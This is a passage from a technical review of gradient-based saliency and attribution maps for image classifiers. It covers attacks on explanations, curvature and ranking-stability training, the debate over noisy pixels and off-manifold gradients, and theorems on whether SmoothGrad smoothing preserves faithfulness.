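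They explain this geometrically. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any point on it is perpendicular to it. To turn the gradient without changing the score, an attacker has to move the input along the surface to a point where the surface faces another way. For example, if the score is the distance of (x1, x2) from the origin, its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its equal-score surfaces are circles. The points (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) both score 0.1 and are only 0.14 apart, but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second, so all the credit moves from x1 to x2.

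Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the surface's largest curvature times the length of the shortest path along it. In the example, the curvature is 10 and the path is 0.157 long, so the limit is 1.57, and the actual change is 1.41. On a heavily folded surface, the path can also be much longer than the straight line, which allows very similar inputs to have very different maps. The theorem shows that a large change requires a lot of curvature, but not that an attacker can produce any target map on a curved surface. It also covers only gradient maps, although the attack worked on others too.

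### Training for lower curvature

Their first remedy, in 2019, smoothed the explainer without changing the network. In 2020 they changed the network to reduce its Hessian. They applied weight decay (which penalises large weights), replaced ReLU with softplus during training, and penalised the Hessian directly. Computing the full Hessian takes one backward pass per pixel, so they estimated its size from random vectors.

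They then compared the maps of CIFAR-10 images before and after adding random noise. With all three measures together, the average correlation between the two maps rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for plain gradients and from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients. Strong settings reduced accuracy, but moderate ones did not. The gain is large, but random noise is a much easier test than the 2019 targeted attack.

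*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) suggests that raising the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights, can provide some of this stability. Training with large steps cannot settle where the loss curves sharply as a function of the weights, so it favours flatter solutions. The paper proves that, under certain idealised conditions, these solutions also have less curvature as a function of the input. Raising the learning rate added almost nothing to training time, while an explicit curvature penalty made training about four times slower.

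The stability gains often don't extend to attention maps, which use a transformer's attention weights as the attribution. Softmax makes these weights add up to 1. A higher learning rate lets that total concentrate on fewer positions, so an attacker can shift it more. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the softmax normalisation, the gains returned.

Users usually look at the few highest-ranked features, and even low curvature may not keep those stable. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo et al., NeurIPS 2024) showed that a map can stay close to the original in Euclidean distance and still lose most of its top pixels. If feature i leads feature j by a gap h, and the gap changes at a rate of at most R nearby, their order cannot flip for any step shorter than h/R. With a gap of 0.5 and a rate of 10, the order holds for steps below 0.05.

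Their training method, R2ET, works on both parts of this fraction by rewarding wide gaps between the top features and the rest, and penalising the Hessian. They tested it by attacking the feature ranking while keeping predictions nearly constant. The table gives the percentage of top features that remained at the top after the attack, counting the top 8 for the census records and the top 50 for the other data.

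| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Hessian penalty | R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 87.6 | 68.4 | 87.1 | 92.1 |
| MNIST (digits) | 59.0 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 66.5 | 61.6 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| ADHD (brain networks) | 45.5 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 71.6 |

On the two image collections, the Hessian penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain. On the census records, the penalty alone gives no gain, and a version of R2ET without it scored 97.5. The gap also mattered more than curvature in COMPAS, where the number of steps an attacker needed to flip the first pair of features correlated at 0.89 with the average gap around the input and at only 0.06 with the size of the Hessian. That comparison comes from one model on one dataset, but it fits the fraction h/R, in which a low R gives little protection if h is close to zero.

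### Self-explaining networks and their concepts

In the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the score is θ(x)·h(x), where h(x) holds the values of the learned concepts and θ(x) their weights. For digits, a concept might respond to diagonal strokes, and the network illustrates it with the training images that activate it most. The stability condition is

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

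for nearby inputs. It allows the weights to change only as fast as the concepts do, but places no limit on how fast the concepts change with the pixels.

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST. They then altered a handwritten 9, by at most 0.3 per pixel, until its concept values resembled those of a 2. The network still labeled the image a 9, and the weights it gave the concepts hardly changed. Across the test set, the attack typically brought an image's concept values closer to those of some image from another class than they had originally been to those of any other image in its own class.

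A second design, PrototypeDL, compares each image with learned prototype digits. Its weights are constant, so it scores zero everywhere on the stability measure, which is a perfect result. Zheng and colleagues altered an image of a 2 so that its closest prototype became a 0, although the network still labelled it "2". The measure cannot detect this change because it measures only how stable the weights are. In the first network, the attack can even improve the score, since moving the concepts a long way enlarges the denominator and lowers the ratio.

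### Robust labels and the dispute of 2024

Adversarial training, the standard way to defend a network's predicted labels against attack, trains the network on adversarial examples. Several groups had reported that it also stabilises explanations, and that the robustness of labels and of explanations rises together. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) dispute that the link is strong.

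Their first experiment reproduces it. Using TRADES, a form of adversarial training with adjustable strength, they raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 35 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell from 79 to 60 per cent. Their score for "explanation robustness" rose from 6.2 to 11.6. To separate the two properties, they then added a term to adversarial training that either penalised or rewarded changes in the map under random noise. The results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 are below, with distances in units of 10⁻⁷. The share of the distance closed is calculated from their figures.

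| Training | Distance to target map before attack | After attack | Share closed | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 32.0 | 21.9 | 32% | 29.1% |
| Changes in map penalised | 12.0 | 8.0 | 33% | 29.7% |
| Changes in map rewarded | 70.2 | 36.3 | 48% | 29.3% |

Chen, Huang and colleagues count a larger distance after the attack as greater robustness, so the network trained to have steady maps ranks last and the one trained to have unsteady maps ranks first. But this is the distance between the attacked map and the target, which doesn't directly measure how far the map has moved from the original. A network whose maps are all small or similar starts close to any target and so scores badly. Relative to the starting distance, the attack made the most progress against the network ranked first. The TRADES result has the same weakness, since the attack closed 40 per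 cent of the distance at the lowest strength and 38 per cent at the highest. The higher score came almost entirely from a larger starting distance, as Chen, Huang and colleagues observe.

The study gives good evidence that label robustness does not determine how an explanation behaves, since three networks with equally robust labels had very different maps. This claim is narrower than the study's title suggests. The study does not establish which network had the most stable explanations, because the network penalized for changes may simply have learned to produce fainter maps.

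### Does retraining answer the question or change the model?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked in 2018 about explaining a given predictor, but every training method described here produces a different predictor. Similar accuracy doesn't make the old and new networks equivalent. Chen, Guo and colleagues reported only models that separated the classes about as well as the ordinary one, but R2ET is designed to widen the gaps between features, so it changes how much the network relies on each.

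Even two networks that make identical predictions on every realistic image can have different gradient maps. Realistic images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function defined on such a surface can extend to the rest of the space with any derivatives perpendicular to the surface. For example, if x2 is always 0 in real data, the ripple scorer and the plain score x1 make the same predictions, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, 0).

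Guarantees of stability can also involve a substitution. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers maps that provably stay the same under any change to the input within a certain Euclidean distance. When a certificate depends on smoothing the classifier itself to obtain a known Lipschitz constant, *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* warns that the smoothed classifier is worse at telling classes apart. The explanation also then describes the smoothed classifier instead of the one that someone asked to have explained.

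None of this is a problem for a hospital that puts the retrained network into use, because the stable map describes the network that makes the decisions. But if the hospital keeps the old network, the map describes a network that isn't in use. The map is even less useful to an engineer looking for a fault in the old network, because retraining may have removed the fault.

Someone studying the phenomenon can choose a smoother model, which is often sensible, but a curvature penalty removes real patterns as readily as noise. Suppose the outcome does follow the ripple, and a developer minimises squared error plus 10⁻⁶ times the squared curvature. Dropping the ripple adds only 0.00005 to the average squared error, while keeping it in full adds 0.005 through the penalty. The total is lowest when the model keeps the ripple at about 1 per cent of its true height. The resulting gradient map would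 be extremely stable, but it would attribute almost nothing to x2 even though x2 has a real effect.

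## Whether noisy pixels carry information about the model

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would show the noisy pixels to anyone debugging a model. This helps only if the scattered bright pixels in a gradient map carry information about the network, and researchers have good evidence on both sides of that question. Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what a bright pixel is supposed to mean.

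### Two explanations for the speckle

A speckled map may be faithful to the network, or the speckle may come from "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". Smilkov and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, because there is no reason to expect ordinary training to make derivatives vary smoothly.

Their main evidence is a plot of one pixel's derivatives as a photograph gradually changes into a copy with faint random noise (standard deviation 0.01) in every pixel. The derivatives for red, green and blue all fluctuated strongly, so the pixel's brightness in the heatmap depends on which of these nearly identical photographs someone explains.

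This evidence comes from one pixel in one photograph, followed in one random direction, and Smilkov and colleagues called their account a conjecture. They allowed that averaging might sharpen maps for other reasons, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists another hypothesis, saturation, which is the levelling-off of the score that Integrated Gradients is meant to handle. Saturation explains why important pixels stay dark, but it doesn't explain why unimportant ones light up.

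The plot cannot settle which explanation is right, because every derivative on it is correct. Whether the fluctuations are meaningless depends on which of three claims someone takes a bright pixel to support:

- **Sensitivity:** changing this pixel slightly in this image changes the score.
- **Reliance:** the network uses the pixel, or a pattern that includes it, across the data, so removing the pattern from many images would change its predictions.
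- **Relevance:** the pattern goes with the true class, whether or not any network uses it.

An exact gradient measures only how sensitive a model is to small enough changes in its input. At x2 = 0, the ripple scorer is as sensitive to x2 as to x1. But it hardly relies on x2, because the ripple can change the label only when an input's score is already within 0.01 of the threshold. Whether x2 is relevant depends on whether the real outcome also ripples with x2.

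### Imperceptible patterns that predict the class

The best evidence that faint detail can matter comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, and call it useful if it correlates with the true class. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the class after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. Suppose cat photographs contain a texture with an amplitude of 0.01 and dog photographs contain its negative. The texture predicts the class perfectly, but an adversary who can change each pixel by 0.02 can turn either texture into the other, so the feature is useful and non-robust.

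To find out whether real images contain such features, they built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. They chose a target class for each training image, altered the image very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that a person would still easily recognise as a frog might now be labelled "truck". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes.

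| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, target fixed by original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network can only have learned the link between images and classes from the tiny alterations, so those alterations must contain patterns that also occur in real trucks. With random targets, the alterations might also have added a little of the target's visible shape, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a finding that this accounts for a small amount of accuracy. Fixed targets rule out this explanation, because if every frog has the label "truck", a network that learns from shapes will call real frogs trucks and fail the test. Accuracy was lower with fixed targets but still far above chance.

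This establishes relevance, at least within these datasets. A second experiment tests reliance more directly. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues altered an unrelated image until the two had matching representations in an ordinary network's last hidden layer, then gave the altered image the training image's label. A new network trained on the altered images was 87.7 per cent accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but 0 per cent accurate under attack. When they matched the representations of an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 85.4 and 21.9 per cent. The ordinary network had therefore extracted highly predictive but very fragile information from the images.

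They also argue that some methods, including SmoothGrad, make saliency maps look better by building in human expectations, and that these methods hide predictive features that the network uses. In their view, no explanation of a network that relies on such features can be both faithful and meaningful to people. If they are right, a pixel should not be removed from the map just because it looks random to a person.

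But they did not examine any maps in these experiments, and an alteration spread over thousands of pixel values can be predictive as a whole even if some bright pixels in a gradient map belong to no predictive pattern. They also acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that carries over to ordinary images. A network can therefore be sensitive to irrelevant changes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the original training results and also separates adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from those that are merely bugs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the mislabelling test to five medical image collections and finds the same kind of predictive patterns, so they are not limited to everyday photographs.

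*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) tests the scattered pixels more directly. Its procedure deletes pixels while preserving the network's confidence as far as possible, until 5 per cent remain in a CIFAR-10 image (about 51 pixels) or 10 per cent in an ImageNet photograph. In some CIFAR-10 images, a small subset of pixels was enough for the original network to be at least 99 per cent confident. New classifiers are then trained on the remaining pixels alone and tested on images reduced in the same way. If they succeed, those pixels carry real statistical information, even when a person sees nothing in them. However, the retraining test is weakened because the original network determines which pixels remain, so their positions alone could reveal its prediction.

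It is less clear how much these patterns reveal about the objects in the pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared robust and non-robust features across four ways of training a network, only one of which was ordinary supervised classification. On CIFAR-10, their usefulness scores were close for classification alone, at 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones, but their worst scores across the four were 0.791 and 0.307. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) points out that this result does not contradict the usefulness of non-robust features for classification. An explanation of what a classifier relies on still needs to include them, though there is less reason to think that they reveal anything about the objects themselves.

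### Detail that comes from the architecture

Some of the speckle would appear whatever the network had learned. Many image networks shrink the image as they process it, for example by moving a small filter two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2×2 filter whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Because the filter's positions never overlap, each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 for one pixel in every block of four and 1 for the others, a regular pattern that does not depend on the image.

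Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group, has a similar effect because only that value receives any gradient. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a gradient consists of fine, rapidly alternating detail. In a ResNet-50, the amount rose sharply at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so training cannot be the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling greatly changed the result.

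They also filtered out the fine detail and used what remained to predict the score at slightly altered images. The predictions were almost as good as those from the full gradient, and better than those from a gradient of zeros or one with its entries shuffled, so the fine detail added little for the alterations they tried. An adversary could still change the score by choosing an alteration that matches the fine detail, because the derivatives are correct. Architectural speckle therefore supports the claim that the score is sensitive to those pixels, but because it also appears in an untrained network, it is not evidence that the model relies on them or that they are relevant.

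### Directions in which real images never vary

A photograph can change in far fewer ways than its pixels can. The object may turn or the light may fade, but the pixels never change independently of one another. Researchers call the thin surface that realistic images occupy a manifold. Its tangent space at an image contains the directions in which it can change slightly and still look real. Any gradient g splits into a part g_on within the tangent space and a part g_off at right angles to it. For a small realistic change v,

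s(x + v) − s(x) ≈ g·v = g_on·v

because g_off·v is zero. The off-manifold part may be large and may light up much of the heatmap, but to first order it has no effect on how the score varies among real images.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured the two parts of the gradient in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. They needed images with a known tangent space, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it, and used it to generate 1,024-pixel handwritten digits from ten numbers each. For a classifier with over 99 per cent accuracy, the part of the gradient in the tangent space had, on average, only 0.31 of the gradient's length, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. This means that about 90 per cent of the gradient's squared length was off the manifold.

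The tangent part was structured and often made sense, while the off-manifold part consisted of seemingly unrelated spots. For a 3, for instance, the tangent part gave negative values to the regions that would complete an 8. People judged the tangent part more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons. But Bordt and colleagues note that even a random vector in the tangent space looks structured, so looking structured doesn't prove that a map describes the model.

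Good accuracy does not remove the off-manifold part. The fraction in the tangent space rose quickly early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also proved that a classifier can make no test errors while its gradient lies entirely in the tangent space for just under half of the inputs and entirely outside it for just under another half. They conclude that the off-manifold part is not an explanation, even if it is highly salient to the model. That seems right for someone studying digits, but it is too strong for an engineer who expects attacks or a faulty camera. Unrealistic inputs may then reach the network, and the off-manifold part predicts how its output will change under small departures from realistic images.

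These results are compatible with those of Ilyas and colleagues. The digits came from a generator, so directions outside the tangent space carried no information by construction. For photographs, Bordt and colleagues trained and tested on CIFAR-10 images that an autoencoder had rebuilt from 144 numbers, which may well have erased the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. Some of what an autoencoder places off the manifold could be informative in the original photographs. The digit results show that a very accurate network can have a gradient made mostly of uninformative detail, but the uninformative share is uncertain for networks trained on ordinary photographs.

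### The same probabilities with different gradients

A logit gradient can also contain detail that has no connection with the network's predictions at all. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this by adding the same function q(x) to every logit s_i(x). The probability of class i becomes

exp(s_i + q) / Σ_j exp(s_j + q) = exp(q) exp(s_i) / [exp(q) Σ_j exp(s_j)] = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

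which is what it was before. The gradient of the logit, however, changes from ∇s_i to ∇s_i + ∇q, and q can be anything. If q is 50 times the top-left pixel, a heatmap of any class will have a bright dot in that corner for every image, although no probability has moved.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the trick on a VGG19, a standard network trained on ImageNet. In the altered network, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

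In this case the bright corner shows only that the logit is sensitive to those pixels. The predictions do not rely on the corner, and it need not be relevant to any class. This is a more serious problem than the ripple, which changes the score a little and so is part of what the model does. Srinivas and Fleuret also use a ripple. They add it to the training loss to show that switching from logits to the loss does not completely solve the problem.

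The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not discourage a large shift of this kind, but ordinary networks may not develop one. A simple precaution is to explain the difference between two logits, because q cancels in ∇s_i − ∇s_j. It also cancels in the gradient of the log-probability, ∇s_i − Σ_j p_j ∇s_j, where p_j is the probability of class j. However, that gradient is close to zero when the network is nearly certain, so small disturbances can easily distort it. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), attribution methods often do not make clear which output they explain, and the performance of gradient methods varies considerably with the choice.

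Logit gradients look somewhat like the object, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a network's logits also form a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradient reflects this hidden model. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained one network to improve the hidden model and another with a penalty on the size of its gradients. Both had cleaner gradient maps than an ordinary network. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average value and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. The ordinary network's own maps were worse at finding pixels it could do without than the maps from the two specially trained networks. Its gradient is therefore a poor guide to which pixels it relies on, although this doesn't make the gradient wrong, because replacing pixels is a much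 larger change than the gradient describes.

### Why robust models have cleaner maps

Adversarially trained networks tend to have maps with less speckle and clearer outlines. But these maps describe different networks from the ordinary maps, so they don't prove that the speckle in ordinary maps carries no information about the ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues had an accuracy of 90.8 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent for the ordinary one. They argue that it was less accurate because it did not use certain useful but fragile patterns, and some of the missing speckle may have reflected those patterns.

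Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found that much of the change happens off the manifold. They proved that, for very small random noise, the share of the squared change in score caused by off-manifold noise equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. A cleaner gradient in this sense is therefore the same property as robustness to unrealistic changes. They then trained CIFAR-10 networks with increasing pressure to be robust. With little or no pressure, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to realistic ones of the same size. As the pressure rose, sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell while sensitivity to realistic ones stayed roughly constant. Under still more pressure, the networks also stopped responding to realistic changes, accuracy dropped steeply, and the maps became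 less like the images again.

They explain the order by noting that ignoring realistic variation makes the network worse at classifying its training images, whereas ignoring unrealistic variation does not. This supports the view that much of the speckle in an ordinary map reflects sensitivity that the network does not rely on to classify real data. However, as in Bordt and colleagues' work, the tangent directions came from an autoencoder, which may treat some faint but predictive patterns as unrealistic.

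Wang, Fredrikson and Datta offer a geometric account in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021). A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs with different labels, and the direction at right angles to it, the normal, is the most direct way across. For a linear classifier the gradient points along the normal everywhere. In a ReLU network it may instead be normal to the extension of some distant piece of boundary that the input would never reach. Suppose the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved, and let x′ be the closest boundary point to x, with normal n. Then

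‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ ‖x − x′‖

since they take n to be the gradient at x′. If λ is small, the map describes the nearest place where the label would change.

On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find. It averaged 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.41 for a robust one. The share of the map's total attribution inside a hand-drawn box around the object was 0.47 for the ordinary network and 0.60 for the robust one. But the distance is absolute, and robust networks usually have smaller gradients, so part of the drop in distance may be due to fainter maps. Also, in a network with many classes, the boundary between classes i and j lies where their logits are equal, so its normal is ∇s_i − ∇s_j. Wang and colleagues used ∇s_i alone, which a shift q can change without moving the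 boundary.

Some of the cleanliness also depends on the attack that the developers trained against. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, start from the usual attack, which may change every pixel by up to ε. To first order, it can change the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Training against it therefore keeps that sum low, which favours gradients with many entries at or near zero. If the attack's Euclidean length is limited instead, training keeps the gradient's Euclidean length low. For example, the gradient (1, 0) has a smaller absolute sum than (0.6, 0.6), 1 against 1.2, but a greater Euclidean length, 1 against 0.85. Training against the per-pixel attack therefore favours (1, 0), while training against the Euclidean attack favours (0.6, 0.6), which spreads the credit over both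 pixels.

Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer, as the amount of data grows and ε shrinks, using a close variant of adversarial training. Among the most accurate classifiers, training selects one that minimises the average sum of the gradient's absolute values plus a measure of complexity. In experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, stronger per-pixel training made gradients sparser, whereas Euclidean training did not increase a standard measure of sparsity. Yet Bordt and colleagues used Euclidean training when they raised the fraction of the gradient in the tangent space from 0.31 to 0.68 on the generated digits. A gradient can therefore become better aligned with real variation without becoming sparse, and a map may have few bright pixels because of the choice of attack. A sharp map can also be unstable. *Training for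 Trustworthy Saliency Maps* describes the explanations of adversarially trained networks as "sharper but sometimes brittle".

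## Whether smoothing makes an explanation less faithful

Someone explaining a network already in use cannot retrain it to get a more stable attribution map, but can still smooth the map. SmoothGrad does this by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The published theorems seem to conflict on whether the averaged gradient still describes the network accurately.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that a robust model has stable explanations without any extra effort. For a non-robust model, they recommend smoothing, which averages the explanations of nearby inputs using weights set by a kernel. This makes the explanations strictly more stable but can also make them less faithful. They proved that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and found supporting evidence with six explainers and four network designs. However, Yeh,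 Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proved that moderate smoothing can make an explanation both more stable and more faithful.

Read literally, the two results are compatible, since one shows that smoothing can reduce faithfulness and the other that it doesn't have to. Tan and Tian write that their argument holds for any model, but this can't mean that smoothing always does harm, because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere and averaging leaves its map unchanged. We need a definition of faithfulness to tell when smoothing helps and when it hurts.

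### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues treat an attribution as a prediction of how the score will change, and measure how wrong the prediction is. They call the result infidelity:

INFD(φ) = E[ ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )² ]

Here φ is the attribution, I is a random change subtracted from the input x, and E is the average over such changes. The product φ·I is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, and the expression in square brackets is the actual drop. A perfect attribution has an infidelity of zero.

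Whoever runs the test chooses the distribution of I, and that choice largely decides which explainer does best. If I changes one feature at a time by a vanishing amount, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. If I sets one feature at a time to zero, the best attribution equals occlusion after each of its entries is multiplied by the feature's value. If I deletes random sets of features in a particular way, SHAP is best.

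For stability they use max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution within a radius r:

SENS(φ, x) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y within r of x

Max-sensitivity, unlike the local Lipschitz estimate of 2018, doesn't divide by the distance between the inputs, so it stays finite where the gradient of a ReLU network jumps. For the ripple scorer at x2 = 0, with a radius of 0.0315, the gradient's max-sensitivity is 2, because the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1).

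An explainer that returns the same picture for every image has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, but Yeh and colleagues call its explanation vacuous. They therefore look for ways to reduce sensitivity that also reduce infidelity, rather than treating low sensitivity as a goal in itself.

There is reason to expect stability and faithfulness to improve together. If a change has almost the same effect on the score at two neighbouring inputs, but an explainer predicts very different effects, at least one prediction must be wrong. For the ripple scorer, the gradients at x2 = 0 and x2 = 0.0314 predict that a step of 0.1 in x2 will change the score by +0.1 and −0.1, but the actual changes are about −0.005 and +0.005. Yeh and colleagues used this reasoning to derive a lower bound on infidelity, which must be high somewhere nearby if an explanation is much more sensitive than the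 score.

### What the 2019 theorems require

Their first theorem on smoothing bounds the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation at x by the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation at the inputs around x. Smoothing therefore usually improves stability, but the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement at x itself. If x lies well inside a linear region of a ReLU network, the plain gradient has a max-sensitivity of zero at x for a small enough radius. Smoothing mixes in gradients from other regions, so it can make the explanation at x less stable.

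The second theorem concerns faithfulness:

INFD(smoothed, at x) ≤ C2 / (1 − 2√C1) × average INFD(original, at the neighbours of x)

To define the two constants, let D(x) be the actual drop in score when the change I is made at x, and let P(z) be the drop predicted by the attribution at a neighbour z. Then

C1 = average of [D(z) − D(x)]² / average of [P(z) − D(x)]²

with both averages taken over neighbours and changes, at whichever input x makes the ratio largest. C1 is small when the score reacts in much the same way at x and its neighbours while the predictions vary a lot. C2 has the same denominator, but its numerator averages the errors P(z) − D(x) over the neighbours before squaring them. It can never exceed 1, and it is small when the neighbours' errors have opposite signs and cancel.

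Yeh and colleagues state the condition as C1 ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71. But the bound is uninformative unless C1 is below 1/4, because only then is 1 − 2√C1 positive. Even then, it guarantees an improvement on the neighbours' average only if C2 is less than 1 − 2√C1. If C1 is 0.04, for example, C2 must be below 0.6. Both constants depend on the changes I, so smoothing the same map of the same network may satisfy the condition for large changes and fail it for small ones.

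### The best attribution for changes of a given size

We can find out exactly how the size matters when the changes are Gaussian. Let δ be a random change to the input with standard deviation σ in every feature, and let Δ = s(x + δ) − s(x) be its effect on the score. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so adding a change gives the same average as subtracting one, and the infidelity is E[(φ·δ − Δ)²]. To minimise it, set its derivative with respect to φ to zero:

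σ²φ = E[δ Δ] = E[δ s(x + δ)]

The left side is σ²φ because the entries of δ are independent and each has variance σ². The term in s(x) drops out because δ averages to zero. Stein's lemma, which is integration by parts applied to the Gaussian density, then gives

E[δ s(x + δ)] = σ² E[∇s(x + δ)]

so the best attribution is

φ* = E[∇s(x + δ)]

This is the SmoothGrad map at noise level σ with an unlimited number of copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a simplified LIME that fits a linear model to the scores of Gaussian-perturbed copies. It proves that, with enough copies, this version of LIME converges to the same attribution as SmoothGrad.

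Any other attribution φ has a higher infidelity, by an amount that depends only on its distance from the best one:

INFD(φ) = INFD(φ*) + σ² ‖φ − φ*‖²

Of two attributions, the more faithful one for changes of size σ is therefore the one closer to the SmoothGrad average at σ.

For the ripple scorer at x2 = 0, that average is (1, e^(−(100σ)²/2)). The table compares the exact gradient, (1, 1), with the attribution that leaves out the ripple, (1, 0). The figures were calculated for this example and are not published results.

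| Size of change σ | SmoothGrad average | Infidelity of (1, 1) | Infidelity of (1, 0) | Lowest possible infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (1, 0.995) | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.01 | (1, 0.61) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.05 | (1, 0.000004) | 0.00255 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The exact gradient is better by a factor of about 24,000 for changes of size 0.001, but the ranking reverses at a size of about 0.012. At 0.05, the attribution that leaves out the ripple is better by a factor of about 50. The exact gradient's infidelity at that size is 0.00255, the same as that of a blank map, (0, 0).

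Both theorems fit these numbers. Suppose someone smooths the gradient with Gaussian noise of 0.05 and wants to predict the effect of changes of that size. Then C1 is about 0.18 and C2 about 0.11, so the 2019 bound guarantees an infidelity of at most 0.69 times the neighbours' average of 0.00135. The actual infidelity at x2 = 0 is 0.00005. With the same smoothing but changes of size 0.001, C1 is close to 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. Smoothing does reduce faithfulness in this case, as Tan and Tian proved it can.

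Smoothing can also add credit to a feature. Yeh and colleagues constructed a score of two features, a and b, that alternates between following one and following the other. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the score is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b appears irrelevant. But raising b by 4 raises the score to 18. The average gradient over a very large neighbourhood is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts that rise. For a step of 0.05 in b, the average gradient wrongly predicts a small rise, because the score does not change.

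In practice, SmoothGrad uses a limited number of copies. With 50 copies and σ = 0.05, the ripple scorer's second entry is typically off by 0.1, which raises the average infidelity from 0.00005 to about 0.000075. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the number of copies needed for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of features. They also showed that the full average changes between inputs at a rate at most proportional to the largest gradient divided by σ. This limit does not require bounded curvature, so it also holds for ReLU networks.

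### Faithful to the model or to the unsmoothed map

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) measured the faithfulness of a smoothed map by its distance from the original map, which they called the fidelity error. They proved an upper limit on this error that grows in proportion to σ, and found that the measured error rose steadily on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as they added more noise.

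By this definition, the unsmoothed map has no error and smoothing can never improve on it, so the trade-off is partly built into the measure. For the ripple scorer with σ = 0.05, smoothing raises the fidelity error from 0 to 1 but cuts the infidelity for changes of that size about fiftyfold. The definition makes sense for someone who wants the exact derivative.

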